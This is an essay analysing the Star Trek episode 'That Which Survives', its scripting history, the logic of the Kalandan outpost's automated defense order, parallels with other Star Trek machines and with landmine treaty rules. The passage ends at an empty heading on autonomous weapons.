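# Star Trek's "That Which Survives" and a defense program that outlives its makers

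## What happens in "That Which Survives", and how was it written?

NBC first broadcast "That Which Survives", an episode of the American science fiction series *Star Trek*, on 24 January 1969. In the episode, a computer defends an outpost whose builders died out thousands of years ago, because the last order of the outpost's last commander, Losira, is still in force. The computer kills intruders by sending replicas of her, who appear to regret what they do.

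The original *Star Trek*, which ran from 1966 to 1969, follows the crew of the *Enterprise*, a starship that explores unknown worlds. James Kirk is the captain. Spock, the half-human first officer and science officer, prides himself on logic. Leonard McCoy is the ship's doctor, Montgomery Scott its chief engineer and Sulu its helmsman. The crew travel from orbit to the ground by transporter, a machine that takes a person apart and reassembles them somewhere else. They carry handheld sensors called tricorders and beam weapons called phasers.

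Herb Wallerstein directed the episode and John Meredyth Lucas wrote the script. The story was credited to "Michael Richards", a pseudonym of D.C. Fontana, who had been the show's story editor until shortly before then. Lee Meriwether, a former Miss America, played Losira and all the replicas. The episode was the seventeenth of the third and last season. *'That Which Survives' Thrives at 55*, an anniversary article by Tilotta and McAloney (2024), counts it as the 72nd of the series to air.

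### The plot

The *Enterprise* comes across a planet about the size of Earth's moon, with a mass and an atmosphere like Earth's. According to the summary on Memory Alpha, a fan-written *Star Trek* encyclopedia, the planet is only a few thousand years old. Mack (2011) points out in *Star Trek Re-watch* that its plants and air could not have developed naturally in that time. Kirk goes to investigate with McCoy, Sulu and the ship's senior geologist, Lieutenant D'Amato.

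As the transporter begins to send the four men down, a woman in purple appears in the room and tells them not to go. She is a replica, which nobody on the ship learns until the last act. The replica touches the transporter officer, Ensign Wyatt, who collapses and dies while the half-vanished landing party look on. A moment later the party are on the surface, where the ground is heaving. D'Amato's tricorder registers a burst of energy almost too large to measure. The *Enterprise* shakes as well, and when both disturbances stop, the ship is no longer in orbit.

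The landing party cannot explain the ship's disappearance. Sulu thinks it blew up, but Kirk dismisses that because an explosion would have left radiation. McCoy wonders whether it crashed. They need food and water, but every plant is poisonous to humans and there is no sign of rain or surface water. The only other living thing is a virus-like parasite on the plants. During the survey, Sulu picks up a brief magnetic reading, as if a door had opened and shut, and McCoy picks up a strong life reading that vanishes just as fast. A replica has come for D'Amato. He recognizes her as the woman from the transporter room, according to the recap in *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch That Which Survives* (2016), and dies when she touches him. McCoy finds that something has disrupted every cell in D'Amato's body from the inside. Kirk tries to cut a grave with his phaser, but the ground withstands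 the beam, and when they look closer they find that the planet is artificial. They bury D'Amato under rocks instead.

On the *Enterprise*, Lieutenant Rahda, who has taken Sulu's place at the helm, notices that the stars are in the wrong positions. She checks them against a recording from just before the shaking, and Spock works out that the ship has moved 990.7 light years in seconds. The autopsy on Wyatt shows the same damage that McCoy found in D'Amato. Spock orders a return at top speed. Nothing on board seems broken, but Scott complains that the ship feels "wrong", which Spock attributes to emotion. Scott sends an engineer named Watkins to check a valve on the reactor that powers the engines. A replica appears there and asks Watkins about the machinery. He shouts a warning before it kills him.

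Back on the planet, Sulu keeps watch while Kirk and McCoy sleep. A replica walks toward him, and his phaser has no effect on it. It touches his shoulder, destroying the cells there, and the other two come running. The replica insists that it is for Sulu, and when it touches Kirk instead, he is unharmed. Kirk asks how it can destroy people. It answers that it does not want to, then disappears. The three men conclude that a replica can harm only the person it has come for, so the others can protect the target by standing in the way.

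The ship's more urgent problem is that its engines have begun to race. Scott discovers that the emergency bypass, which should relieve an overload, is fused. Fusing it should have required the full power of the ship's phasers, but the replica that killed Watkins evidently did it. With less than fifteen minutes before the engines explode, Scott crawls into a service tunnel to shut off the fuel by hand with a magnetic probe. He sets explosives at the end of the tunnel so that Spock can jettison that section, and Scott with it, if the attempt fails.

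Prompted by Scott's earlier unease, Spock has compared the ship with its ideal condition and found that the entire vessel went through a kind of transporter and came back together slightly out of phase. Scott therefore has to reverse the polarity of the probe, but it jams. He tells Spock several times to jettison him. Spock gives him a few more seconds, and Scott frees the probe and finishes the job with moments left.

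When a replica comes for Kirk, McCoy and Sulu stand between them while Kirk questions it. It gives its name as Losira, commander of the station. It tells Kirk that killing is wrong but that it must kill him to defend the station, even though the people who lived there are gone. Kirk presses it, sensing confusion and loneliness, and it vanishes. The men follow their tricorder readings through a hidden door to a chamber containing the outpost computer, a large glowing cube. Three replicas appear, one for each man, so nobody is free to block. Spock and a security officer, Lemli, then arrive by transporter. Lemli fires at the computer, and the replicas disappear.

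The computer's destruction starts a recording of the real Losira on a screen. She welcomes the fellow Kalandans she expects to be watching. She explains that her people accidentally created a disease while building the planet, and that it has killed everyone else at the outpost. She doubts she will live until help comes, so she has set the defense to work automatically against all life except Kalandans.

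Her message ends there, and the landing party has to guess the rest. McCoy supposes that supply ships carried the disease to the Kalandans' home planets and that it wiped out the species, which would explain why no one ever came. The others reason that the computer used Losira's image because it had no other, and that it copied her so closely that the copies felt her guilt. The title comes from the last exchange, in which Spock remarks that beauty is transitory and Kirk answers "Beauty survives", according to Memory Alpha.

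The computer kills only three people in the episode, Wyatt, D'Amato and Watkins, all from the *Enterprise*. Losira's people died of the disease. The episode shows no earlier victims and doesn't establish whether anyone else landed in the thousands of years between Losira's death and Kirk's arrival. The defense may have killed many travelers, or it may have been inactive until Kirk's landing party of four stepped onto a transporter pad.

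### Outlines and drafts

Fontana's original outline, "Survival", dated 8 March 1968, did not include Losira. Tilotta and McAloney compare it with the finished episode. In the outline, the outpost computer generates an energy being with talons, which absorbs phaser fire and heat and rips a crewman named Dawson apart. The being also captures McCoy and leaves a metal version of him in his place, while the real doctor is imprisoned in the computer's cave. The idea of copying people was therefore present from the beginning, but the decision to copy a dead woman and make the copy the killer came later.

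This outline lacks much of the final plot. Nobody sabotages the engines, and the voyage back to the outpost is routine, even dull. Chekov, another regular character, is in the landing party, and Sulu stays on the ship. The outline is clearer than the episode about why the *Enterprise* came back together incorrectly. The outpost had trouble transporting anything so large and made an error.

The outline differs most from the broadcast episode in its ending. Kirk and Chekov find the real McCoy and escape the being while the computer is busy with the returning *Enterprise*. Kirk then advises Starfleet, which operates the ship, to destroy the planetoid or declare it off limits, and the crew drop warning buoys around it. The buoys would serve little purpose if the defense no longer worked, so the outline presumably leaves it running, whereas in the broadcast episode the crew destroy it with a phaser.

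It is harder to tell whether the taloned being felt anything about its victims. Tilotta and McAloney mention no remorse, and remorse would seem odd in a creature that tears people to pieces. But they list only the major differences, so the omission is weak evidence that the outline had none.

Memory Alpha also describes an outline of 8 August in which the image of Losira was more brutal than on screen and caused the crew to fight among themselves, much as they do in another third-season episode, "The Tholian Web". The account of the fighting may well be right, but the name is doubtful. Tilotta and McAloney find that the first script, a month later, called the character Osira the Thalassan, and that she became Losira the Kalandan only in later versions. Memory Alpha has probably applied the familiar name to an earlier version of the character.

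Sources also give conflicting dates for the scripts. The best guide is the Online Archive of California's *Finding aid for the Gene Roddenberry Star Trek Television Series Collection*, since it catalogs the surviving papers of the show's creator. It lists three outlines, dated 8 March, 12 April and 8 August 1968, and Memory Alpha gives the same dates. It then lists a revised script dated 13 September and a final draft dated 16 September, each 62 pages long. It doesn't list Lucas's first draft, which Memory Alpha dates to 8 September and Tilotta and McAloney date to 9 September.

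Memory Alpha's timeline dates the final draft to 20 September, but a note further down the same page dates it to the 16th. Tilotta and McAloney also mention a script of 20 September, which they call the *revised* final draft. This suggests that the final draft is the script in the archive, from the 16th, and that the script of the 20th is a revision of it.

According to Memory Alpha, Arthur Singer, the season's story consultant, wrote the script of the 20th, and Fred Freiberger, the season's producer, made more changes on 24 and 25 September. Filming began on the 26th and finished on 3 October.

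Some of the late changes were to minor characters. Tilotta and McAloney recount that Dawson became D'Amato right before filming. The ship's second doctor was originally a man called M'Boya. He was cut from the middle drafts, where Nurse Chapel spoke his lines, and returned as Dr. M'Benga a few days before filming. Rahda combines two male lieutenants from the first draft. The computer, a cube, sits in the middle of its chamber in the shooting script but hangs from the ceiling on screen.

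### Fontana's pseudonym and departure

Fontana's name was no longer on the episode when it aired. She had started on *Star Trek* as Roddenberry's secretary, then written for it, and at 27 had become its story editor, a post she held until the end of the second season. In her own account, quoted in Memory Alpha's *D.C. Fontana*, she told Roddenberry that she "wanted to freelance and write for other series" while still writing scripts for his, and he agreed. In February 1968 she received a contract that guaranteed her three scripts, with an option for three more, and "Survival" followed in March.

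The freelance arrangement went badly. Her first third-season episode to air, "The Enterprise Incident", came back heavily rewritten, with a seduction scene between Spock and an enemy commander that she didn't find believable. She recalled, in remarks quoted in TVLine's *Why Star Trek's First Female Writer Wanted Her Name Removed*, that she wanted to take her name off it and Roddenberry talked her out of it, but "I ended my contract shortly thereafter."

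She cannot have stopped work at once, because the Online Archive of California lists two outlines by her for "The Way to Eden" from July and August 1968, after the final draft of "The Enterprise Incident" in June. Those two episodes and "That Which Survives" make three third-season stories, the number guaranteed in her contract. Ending the contract may have meant only that she and the show did not go on to the three optional stories.

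"That Which Survives" and "The Way to Eden" both credit Michael Richards, a pseudonym of Fontana's. She used pseudonyms often, and years later put a different one, J. Michael Bingham, on an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* that displeased her. Memory Alpha says she used one for "That Which Survives" because she was frustrated by what had happened to her premise. Tilotta and McAloney write only that she was "reportedly" unhappy with the rewrites. Neither source quotes her on this episode. Still, the explanation is believable, because it fits what she said about "The Enterprise Incident" and because the change from a taloned monster to a remorseful commander was so large.

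Susan Wright later wrote about the outpost in *One Small Step*, a novel in the *Star Trek: Gateways* series. The novel expands the episode's story and uses its unsolved mysteries to connect the original crew with the other books in the series.

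## How does the Kalandan defense work, and what did its order leave out?

Losira announces her standing order in the recorded message that closes the episode. A review on the m0vie blog quotes the relevant lines: "I will set the outpost controls on automatic" and "The computer will selectively defend against all life forms but our own." She is telling her people what she is about to do, and the episode never shows the settings she then entered, but these lines are still the best evidence of what she told the computer to do.

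### What the order covers

Putting the controls on automatic removed people from the decision to use the defense. Somebody at the outpost presumably used to make that decision, and Losira was the last person left who could. The automatic system distinguishes visitors only by species, so it lets Kalandans land and treats everyone else as an intruder, whether they have come to conquer the planet or, like D'Amato, to study its rocks.

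The computer evidently applies the order only to visitors. Read literally, "all life forms" would include the poisonous plants and the parasite that lives on them, but the computer leaves both alone. A literal reading would also let an unmanned probe land, since a probe isn't alive, though nobody in the episode tries that.

Losira expected a supply ship to come, probably after her death. In Mack's recap, she is the last of an advance force the Kalandans sent to crew the outpost. In Keith DeCandido's *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* (2016), her purpose is to stop anyone else from claiming the planet. If so, she needed a caretaker for the time between her death and the next ship's arrival. Nothing in her message suggests that she imagined a gap of thousands of years.

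The outpost had just produced a deadly disease, but the order fails as a quarantine because it admits the one species the disease is known to kill and keeps out all others. Losira separately warned the Kalandans about the disease in her message. Strangers get no such warning until Lemli's phaser shot destroys the computer and starts the recording.

Losira's two-sentence order has no end date and no instructions for what to do if no ship ever comes. It also sets no limit on force. "Defend" could mean anything from locking a door to killing, so the killing came from the computer or from settings older than the order. The order makes no exception for visitors who would leave if asked, and it names nobody who could cancel it after Losira's death, although an arriving Kalandan perhaps could have.

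The episode also never explains why the Kalandans thought the planet needed such a defense, an omission Dayton Ward complains about in the analysis accompanying Mack's recap. The *Star Trek* novelist Christopher L. Bennett, commenting under DeCandido's review, found the landscape so barren that he wondered what the Kalandans were bothering to protect.

### The defense, step by step

The *Enterprise* orbits unharmed while Kirk and Spock discuss how odd the planet is. The defense begins only when the landing party starts to transport down, so an attempt to land seems to trigger it. The replica in the transporter room calls out "Stop! You must not go!" and then kills Wyatt, who, as Mack points out, was the only person who could have halted the transport. The four men in the landing party could no longer obey the warning, and Wyatt had no time to act on it.

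The computer then removes the ship by taking it apart and reassembling it far away. Apart from Wyatt, the crew suffers nothing worse than bumps and bruises, according to Memory Alpha. Spock calculates that the return trip will take 11.337 hours. Removing the ship therefore gains the computer about half a day, but it also strands the landing party on the planet that the computer was supposed to keep them off.

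The replicas know a surprising amount about their targets. The one that comes for D'Amato recites his name and professional record. Before Watkins dies, he shouts to Scott that the strange woman "knows the entire plan of the Enterprise", in Memory Alpha's wording. Mack thinks the replica reads Watkins's mind, and *Episode Review of Star Trek* (2008), a fan's review on a University of Maryland astronomy site, gives the same explanation. That would explain why it asks him about machinery it has come to sabotage, since the question would make him think of the answer. Alternatively, the computer may have learned the ship's layout and copied the crew's records while it had the *Enterprise* in pieces. The episode doesn't settle the matter.

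While the ship is on its way back, the computer sabotages it by fusing the engine bypass. On the planet, Kirk's phaser suddenly overloads, and he throws it away just before it explodes. *Episode Review of Star Trek* treats the overload as another attempt by the replica to kill the party. The engine sabotage would have killed everyone on board, and the phaser might have killed all three men. The rule that a replica can harm only the person it has come for therefore applies only to its touch, and the computer has other weapons.

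Reviewers have found the touch a strange choice of weapon. Ward doubts that sending one replica after one person is a practical strategy. *Episode Review of Star Trek* asks why the computer doesn't give a replica a phaser, or put a little ordinary matter in the ship's antimatter fuel, which would blow up the *Enterprise* at once. Most likely, the writers wanted a menace that the heroes could survive. In the story, the method works on Wyatt, D'Amato and Watkins, none of whom has a colleague free to step in. It fails on Sulu and then on Kirk because other men get in the way.

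After those two failures, the computer sends three replicas at once, one for each man. Ward complains that this doesn't happen until the fourth encounter, but it was the right correction. The men can only scatter and keep moving, and a replica would eventually have caught one of them.

The computer may have lured the men into the chamber. The door in the rock opens by itself as they approach, and in Mack's recap they realize that something has led them there. Luring them would have been a poor plan, since it brought armed men to the one object on the planet that they needed to destroy. It also fits badly with what the replica told Kirk shortly before, that it could not let them enter the station. The door may just have been automatic. The computer may also have been able to produce three replicas at once only inside the chamber, in which case its change of tactics owes less to learning than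 it seems.

### Judgment about means and about ends

The outpost computer uses considerable judgment in carrying out its order to kill, but none about whether to kill. It separates the intruders from their ship and finds a weak point in the engines, the bypass, which a machine with no judgment at all could not have found. It also changes its tactics when they fail, unless the change was possible only in the chamber. Its choices are not always good, as the reviewers' complaints show.

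The defense has no way to judge whether its order should still be carried out. The replica sent to kill Kirk tells him that the people of the station "are no more", so that information was somewhere in the system, but the killing continued.

This is less damning than it sounds, because Losira already knew that her crew were dead and gave the order for that reason. The order was pointless because her whole species had died out, which McCoy can only guess from the fact that no ship ever came. The computer had had the same clue for thousands of years. Ward writes that the guardian "doesn't realize its mission no longer seems to have a purpose." Even if it had realized this, it might have carried on, because Losira's order included no instruction to stop in that case.

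### Four safeguards Losira could have added

Losira could have added one more sentence to her order. Whether it was worth adding depends on whether it would have saved Wyatt, D'Amato and Watkins, and on what Losira, who feared that help would come late, would have lost by adding it.

An expiry date would have saved all three. The episode gives no schedule for the supply ships, but if they came once a year, a limit of a century would have allowed for a hundred missed ships and still switched off the defense long before the *Enterprise* arrived. The drawback is that a relief ship arriving after the date might find strangers living on the planet. Losira could have made that risk as small as she liked by choosing a later date. Even a limit of a thousand years, far longer than anyone would expect a supply ship to be delayed, would probably have been short enough.

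Losira might instead have told the computer to check that Kalandans still existed, which is closer to what she cared about but much harder to do. The computer could put a replica aboard a ship many light years away, so perhaps it could also have checked the Kalandans' home planets, though the episode never establishes how far away they were. If it could only listen for a signal, it would have had to interpret silence. Losira wrote the order to cover a period of silence, so a computer that soon treated silence as extinction would have abandoned the outpost just when she needed it defended. One that required proof of extinction might have gone on killing forever. The workable version is to give up after a very long silence. This would have saved all three victims, and it amounts to an expiry date that restarts whenever a Kalandan makes contact.

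Both of those are stop conditions, rules for when an order ceases to apply. Even with both in place, the computer would have killed a harmless traveler who landed in the year after Losira died, when the Kalandans may still have been alive and the order still made sense. Protecting that traveler would have required a safeguard that works while the order is in force.

The order could have required a proper warning. The replica's cry in the transporter room came too late to serve as one, because the killing followed at once. Had the computer told the *Enterprise* in orbit that the planet belonged to someone and allowed time to leave, Wyatt would have lived at least until Kirk decided whether to go. All three crew members who died would have survived if Kirk had then stayed away. He might still have landed, because his job is to explore unknown worlds and a voice from a planet that shouldn't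 exist is a good reason to look closer. Losira would have lost the advantage of surprise, but that matters little to a defense that can throw a starship that far. A warning might even have helped her, since the crew destroyed the computer only because it had attacked them.

The remaining possibility is a way for strangers to ask for a halt. On its own, this would not have saved Wyatt, who died within moments of the replica's appearance, and probably not D'Amato or Watkins, who were alone and didn't know what they were facing. Kirk is the first to reason with a replica at any length, and by then all three are dead. Of the four options, this one would also have weakened Losira's defense the most. With no Kalandan left to hear the request, the computer would have had to decide whom to believe, and an invader could make the same request as a geologist. A narrower version, in which the computer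 stops attacking while visitors leave, would have weakened the defense very little, but the computer would also have had to bring back the ship so that the landing party could leave.

The expiry date offers the most benefit for the effort. It would have saved everyone who died in the episode, Losira could have added it in a few words, and the machine could have followed it without making any judgment.

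### Is the defense too aggressive?

Zack Handlen, reviewing the episode for *The A.V. Club* in 2010, questioned why the planet's defense system was so needlessly aggressive. DeCandido doesn't mention Handlen, but he offers a possible answer in his own review. He grants that the defense is "particularly brutal" but insists that it is a defense, not an attack. He argues that the replicas are there to protect the planet, that the outpost is very old, and that viewers know nothing about the Kalandans.

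The computer's treatment of the *Enterprise* is the best test of this. The move itself killed no one, so the computer had a way to get rid of visitors and leave them alive. If it had moved the ship a minute earlier, the landing party would still have been on board, and no stranger would have set foot on the planet. Ward wonders whether some remnant of Losira's conscience led the computer to throw the ship away when it might have destroyed it.

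DeCandido's side has one good answer, that the gentler method of moving the ship away didn't work for long. The *Enterprise* turned around immediately, and an enemy warship would have done the same. That might excuse the attack on Watkins and the engines during the return journey, although the computer could presumably have moved the ship a second time. It doesn't excuse the other two deaths, because the replica killed Wyatt before the computer had tried moving the ship, and D'Amato was on foot with no ship to call on. DeCandido is right that the computer was acting in defense, since it ignored the *Enterprise* until someone tried to land, but Handlen is right that it used more force than defense required.

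### Two other weapons whose makers are gone

*Star Trek* had already shown a far less selective weapon in "The Doomsday Machine", broadcast on 20 October 1967. A machine miles long, from another galaxy, cuts planets apart with antiproton beams and uses the rubble as fuel. It has wrecked the starship *Constellation* and killed the ship's crew by destroying the planet where they took refuge. Kirk supposes that it is an ancient doomsday weapon, still running long after whatever war it was meant for.

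The planet killer in "The Doomsday Machine" exempts no species, so it would presumably have destroyed its makers' own planets if they lay in its path. It also travels, so a planet can't avoid it the way a ship can avoid the Kalandan outpost by not landing there. Nobody in the episode finds anything to negotiate with, and Kirk stops the machine only by blowing up the *Constellation* inside it. Losira's order looks restrained by comparison, because she defended one place and thought about whom to let in.

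"The Arsenal of Freedom", an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* broadcast on 11 April 1988, is closer to her case. The m0vie blog calls "That Which Survives" a blueprint for it and considers the later version clunkier and more heavy-handed. A later *Enterprise* visits Minos, a planet of arms dealers who have died out, apparently killed by their own products. An automated salesman still advertises the goods, and flying drones attack the crew as a demonstration. Each drone is harder to beat than the last, so this system also adjusts its methods. Captain Jean-Luc Picard ends the demonstration by telling the salesman he will buy the weapon.

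The sale works as the fourth safeguard, a way for strangers to ask for a halt, although the dealers hardly meant it as one. They needed customers, so they built a machine that responds when someone agrees to buy. Losira only wanted strangers to stay away, so she had no such reason to let them speak. Even so, the sale is a poor safeguard, because nobody tells visitors to Minos about it. Picard came to the planet looking for a missing ship, the *Drake*, whose crew evidently never found out that they could stop the attack by placing an order.

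## Why does Losira regret killing but kill anyway?

The outpost computer carries out Losira's order automatically, but the replicas it sends come close to questioning it. Their regret may delay the killing but can't stop it, because the computer controls the defense.

### What the replicas tell their victims

The first replicas show little reluctance. Memory Alpha's *That Which Survives* quotes one telling the geologist, "I am only for D'Amato," and him answering, "Lucky D'Amato." He seems to take the remark for flirtation, and the replica kills him.

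Sulu, the first target to get help in time, warns the Losira replica sent to kill him that he doesn't want to kill a woman. When he shouts for the others, it tells him "You do not understand" and "I have come for you", as quoted by the m0vie blog. It seems to regard his resistance as a misunderstanding. It says only under Kirk's questioning that it does not want to destroy.

In the second conversation, Kirk asks the replica sent to kill him how it feels about doing so. It answers that killing is wrong but that it must. When Kirk senses its loneliness and presses it, it vanishes.

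One line may express the same loneliness. A listener commenting on Mission Log's *That Which Survives*, the page for a *Star Trek* podcast episode, quotes a replica as saying, "I must touch you. Then I will live as one", down to the cells and chromosomes. The listener suggests that the replica touches people to check their genetic identity, which would help explain why it harms only its target. But "live as one" is a strange way to describe an identity check and sounds like something a lonely person might say.

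Whatever Kirk achieved by talking does not last, because a replica comes for him again in the computer's chamber.

### Where the regret comes from

The landing party thinks the computer copied Losira too closely. Nobody can check this, since Lemli has just shot the computer, but it would explain why the weapon has a conscience. A weapon has no use for one, and its designer is unlikely to have added it on purpose. The taloned being in Fontana's first outline apparently had no conscience.

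It is less clear why the computer copied Losira's personality, since the replica only had to touch people to kill them. Perhaps the computer couldn't copy a body without the mind, though nobody in the episode suggests this. It moved the *Enterprise* by taking apart and rebuilding the whole ship, including the crew, and it may make replicas in a similar way.

The real Losira shows no guilt in her recording, and she had no reason to, because the automatic defense had not yet killed anyone. She left the killing to a machine, which accidentally passed it to replicas very like her. Their regret suggests how she might have felt about her order if she had had to carry it out herself.

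Lee Meriwether, who played Losira, called her "a computerized image, but she had a soul" in an interview for StarTrek.com's *Where Are They Now?* (2011). She described the living woman as a compassionate commander who cared deeply for her people. Meriwether had to show Losira killing without wanting to, but without being so dramatic that the conflict would "look false". She compared the part to the role she was about to perform in *Long Day's Journey into Night*, which also required her to divide her mind.

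When the interviewer asked Meriwether whether "I am for you" had struck her as brilliant or silly, she said she loved it. She took the line to mean that the replica has to touch the person, who then has to die, and that the replica knows this and doesn't want it. Her reading is good evidence of what she was trying to put on screen, but weaker evidence of how the fictional machine works, since an actor may need an inner conflict to play even if the character is only a program.

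### How much of Losira is in the replicas?

The m0vie blog describes the replica as a ghost that is both Losira and not Losira, "alien even to herself", with just enough of her personality left to be horrified by what it does. The blog compares the replicas to the *Enterprise*, which the computer also puts back together wrong. It also interprets Losira as a figure of death, who knows people by name and comes to collect them, and connects her name with Osiris, the Egyptian god of the afterlife. The earlier name that Tilotta and McAloney found, Osira, supports this connection, which may otherwise seem a stretch.

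In *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch*, DeCandido describes the replicas as a mixture of programmed defense and human model, and observes that "the more she's questioned, the less she seems to want" to do her job. The two conversations with Kirk support this, since a replica calls killing wrong only in the second.

In a comment under DeCandido's review, Christopher L. Bennett calls the reluctance "sort of interesting" but sees little depth in it because Losira is "just a preprogrammed entity", probably a hologram. He is right that the replicas keep doing what the computer sends them to do. But if the landing party's explanation is correct, the regret is the only thing about them that nobody programmed, and it works against their purpose. The m0vie blog's reading of Losira as a divided ghost fits the episode best because it explains both the obedience and the horror.

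### Why the regret has no effect on the order

Part of the defense can therefore make judgments about its goals, though the computer shows no sign of doing so. The replica that talks to Kirk knows what it is defending, knows that the station's people are gone and believes that killing is wrong. Anyone with those beliefs and the power to act on them would at least have stopped to reconsider. But the computer, which runs the defense, sends more replicas. Perhaps their doubts never reach it, or perhaps it ignores them because Losira's order doesn't require it to consider them.

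Oddly, nobody left at the outpost could cancel the order, yet the computer was copying the one person who once could. A copy accurate enough to feel Losira's guilt might also have been able to use her authority. The computer evidently uses the copies only as weapons, and the episode never shows one trying to give it an order.

The replicas may also be able to refuse but choose to obey. "Must" can express duty as well as compulsion. Soldiers sometimes kill people and regret it, and a computer that copied Losira's compassion would presumably have copied her sense of duty too. In that case, the replicas would be acting only out of her loyalty to her people. This is hard to rule out, but it fits poorly with the second conversation. A commander acting from duty would probably have told Kirk about the Kalandans she was expecting, but the replica mentions only people who are gone, and becomes confused.

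### Did the regret save the landing party?

Last Movie Outpost's *That Which Survives*, a fan review, credits Kirk with getting Losira to pause "just long enough" for help to arrive and destroy the computer. Memory Alpha reports Losira's regret but does not say it made the rescue possible.

Losira's regret may have helped the landing party a little. After D'Amato's death, one replica came for Sulu and another for Kirk, and both left without killing anyone. If either had kept trying, it might eventually have got past the other two men. The landing party had almost run out of options when Spock and Lemli arrived, so any earlier delay could have mattered.

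However, people also stood in the way of both of those replicas. D'Amato talked to his replica too, though not about killing, and he died because nobody was there to step between them. The replicas also vanish after successful killings, so vanishing isn't a sure sign of guilt. The computer may have withdrawn the two that failed. The men who blocked them probably did more to stop them than Kirk's questions did.

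The replica also revealed some information about the station, but little that the men could use. They found the way in with their tricorders. Their most useful discovery was that a replica can harm only its target, and they did not learn this because of the replica's regret.

### Nomad and the M-5

Kirk had already defeated two machines by argument in episodes that Lucas and Fontana worked on. Lucas wrote the first, "The Changeling", broadcast on 29 September 1967. In it, Nomad, a space probe from Earth, has somehow merged with an alien probe and now "sterilizes", or destroys, anything it considers imperfect. Jammer's Reviews' *The Changeling* puts Nomad's victims in the millions, while DeCandido's *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* entry puts them at four billion. Nomad spares the *Enterprise* because it mistakes Kirk for its creator, a scientist who died hundreds of years earlier.

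Kirk uses that mistake against Nomad by telling it that its creator is dead and that it has confused the two of them. Nomad has therefore made an error, and its own rule requires it to destroy whatever is in error. The crew beam it into space, where it destroys itself. DeCandido finds it absurd that such a powerful machine would break down because an imperfect biological unit "told him he was wrong". It is a little less absurd than he makes it sound, because the argument rests on Nomad's rule and a mistake Nomad really made, not on Kirk's opinion. Kirk even gives up his authority as the supposed creator to point the mistake out.

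The second episode, "The Ultimate Computer", aired on 8 March 1968, the date of Fontana's first outline for "Survival". Fontana wrote the script from a story by Laurence N. Wolfe, and Lucas directed. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, Lucas bought Wolfe's unsolicited script because he could make it quickly and cheaply on the existing *Enterprise* sets. In the story, a computer called the M-5 takes over the ship as a test. Its inventor, Richard Daystrom, modeled it on his own mind. During a war game, the M-5 attacks other starships in earnest and kills the entire crew of one.

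Kirk gets the M-5 to agree that murder is wrong and then makes it recognize that it has committed murder. The M-5 concludes that it must die, and leaves the *Enterprise* defenseless against a counterattack. According to the synopsis on the fan site TrekCore, Daystrom would have abhorred the killing, so his machine is "equally penitent". Spock and Scott finish disconnecting it. Kirk keeps the shields down, gambling that the other ships won't fire on a ship that can't defend itself, and they don't.

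The M-5 is the closer parallel to the replicas because it too has a copied human mind that feels guilty about killing. Unlike the replicas, it controls the weapons, so its guilt can end the attack. But it tries to punish itself by letting other ships destroy the *Enterprise*, which would have killed everyone on board.

Neither argument would work on a replica, because a replica already agrees with Kirk. Nomad didn't know that it had made an error, and the M-5 hadn't faced the fact that it was a murderer, so Kirk had something to prove to each. The replica tells him itself that killing is wrong. Even if he had persuaded it to destroy itself, the computer could have made another.

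Kirk would have had to persuade the computer, which never speaks to him. As far as anyone knows, Losira's order contains no rule against error or murder that he could have used against the computer, and it gives him no authority because he isn't a Kalandan. His only remaining option was to have Lemli fire a phaser at the computer.

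## Which real weapons and AI systems behave like the Kalandan defense?

Landmines are the real weapons most like the Kalandan defense, and at least one critic thinks the episode is about them. The m0vie blog calls Losira "a science-fiction spin on the idea of landmines" and unexploded bombs, and connects her with the Vietnam War, which was still going on when the episode aired. The blog quotes official Vietnamese figures that buried bombs and mines claimed around 105,000 civilian victims between 1975, when the war ended, and 2007.

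This is a critic's reading, and there is no documentation that the writers intended it. Lucas, who wrote the script, told *Starlog* magazine years later that the episode didn't "stir any memories". According to the blog, the campaign against landmines had not yet begun in 1969. Fontana's first outline also gives the reading little support, since a monster with talons doesn't much resemble a mine, although the warning buoys at the end are much like what a responsible army would put around a minefield. The comparison therefore has to rest on how the two weapons work.

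### How a mine outlasts its war

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines for the countries that have joined it. CCW's *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, only restricts the use of mines. It defines a mine as a munition designed to explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". The victim sets it off, so the soldiers who laid it don't have to be there, or even alive. A simple pressure mine doesn't need power, and a peace agreement has no effect on it until somebody digs it up.

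Unlike the outpost computer, a mine can't chase anyone or change its tactics. It detonates whether a soldier or a farmer steps on it, and it can kill members of the army that laid it, whereas Losira's order exempted her own people.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) publishes *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly count of people killed or injured by landmines and other explosives left over from war. The count for 2025 was at least 6,929, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian report, lists 4,930 injured and at least 1,955 killed. The remaining 44 are presumably people whose fate nobody could establish. ICBL (2025) counted 6,279 victims in 2024, so the total rose by about a tenth in a year.

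Some of these people were victims of ongoing wars. Human Rights Watch attributes part of the toll to new use and production of mines, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) names Myanmar's civil war and Syria as the main causes of the rise. Many of the victims were probably killed or injured by mines that still served their owners' purposes.

### Time limits for mines

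The 1996 Protocol requires an expiry date, which Losira left out, for antipersonnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or fires from artillery. Manufacturers must design these mines so that at least 90% destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

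In a field of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could therefore remain after the first month, and up to ten could still work after four months. Anyone clearing the field would have to treat every remaining mine as live, because the dead ones look the same.

The backup is the cleverer of the two mechanisms because a mine that depends on a battery becomes harmless even if everyone forgets about it. The outpost computer, by contrast, stayed dangerous for thousands of years, and the episode shows no maintenance.

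The Protocol allows hand-laid mines to stay active indefinitely, but only inside a marked area that soldiers monitor, with a fence or similar barrier to keep civilians out. The army must clear the mines before it abandons the area, unless it hands them over to another state that accepts responsibility for them. An army is excused only if enemy action forces it out. That exception wouldn't cover the Kalandans, who lost their outpost to a disease they created themselves.

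One clause comes close to requiring a weapon to detect when its order no longer serves a purpose. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, it requires, where feasible, a backup that disables the mine when it "no longer serves the military purpose" it was laid for. A mine cannot detect whether that purpose still exists, so in practice the designer has to guess how long it will last and build that guess into the mine.

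### What the UN talks propose for autonomous weapons

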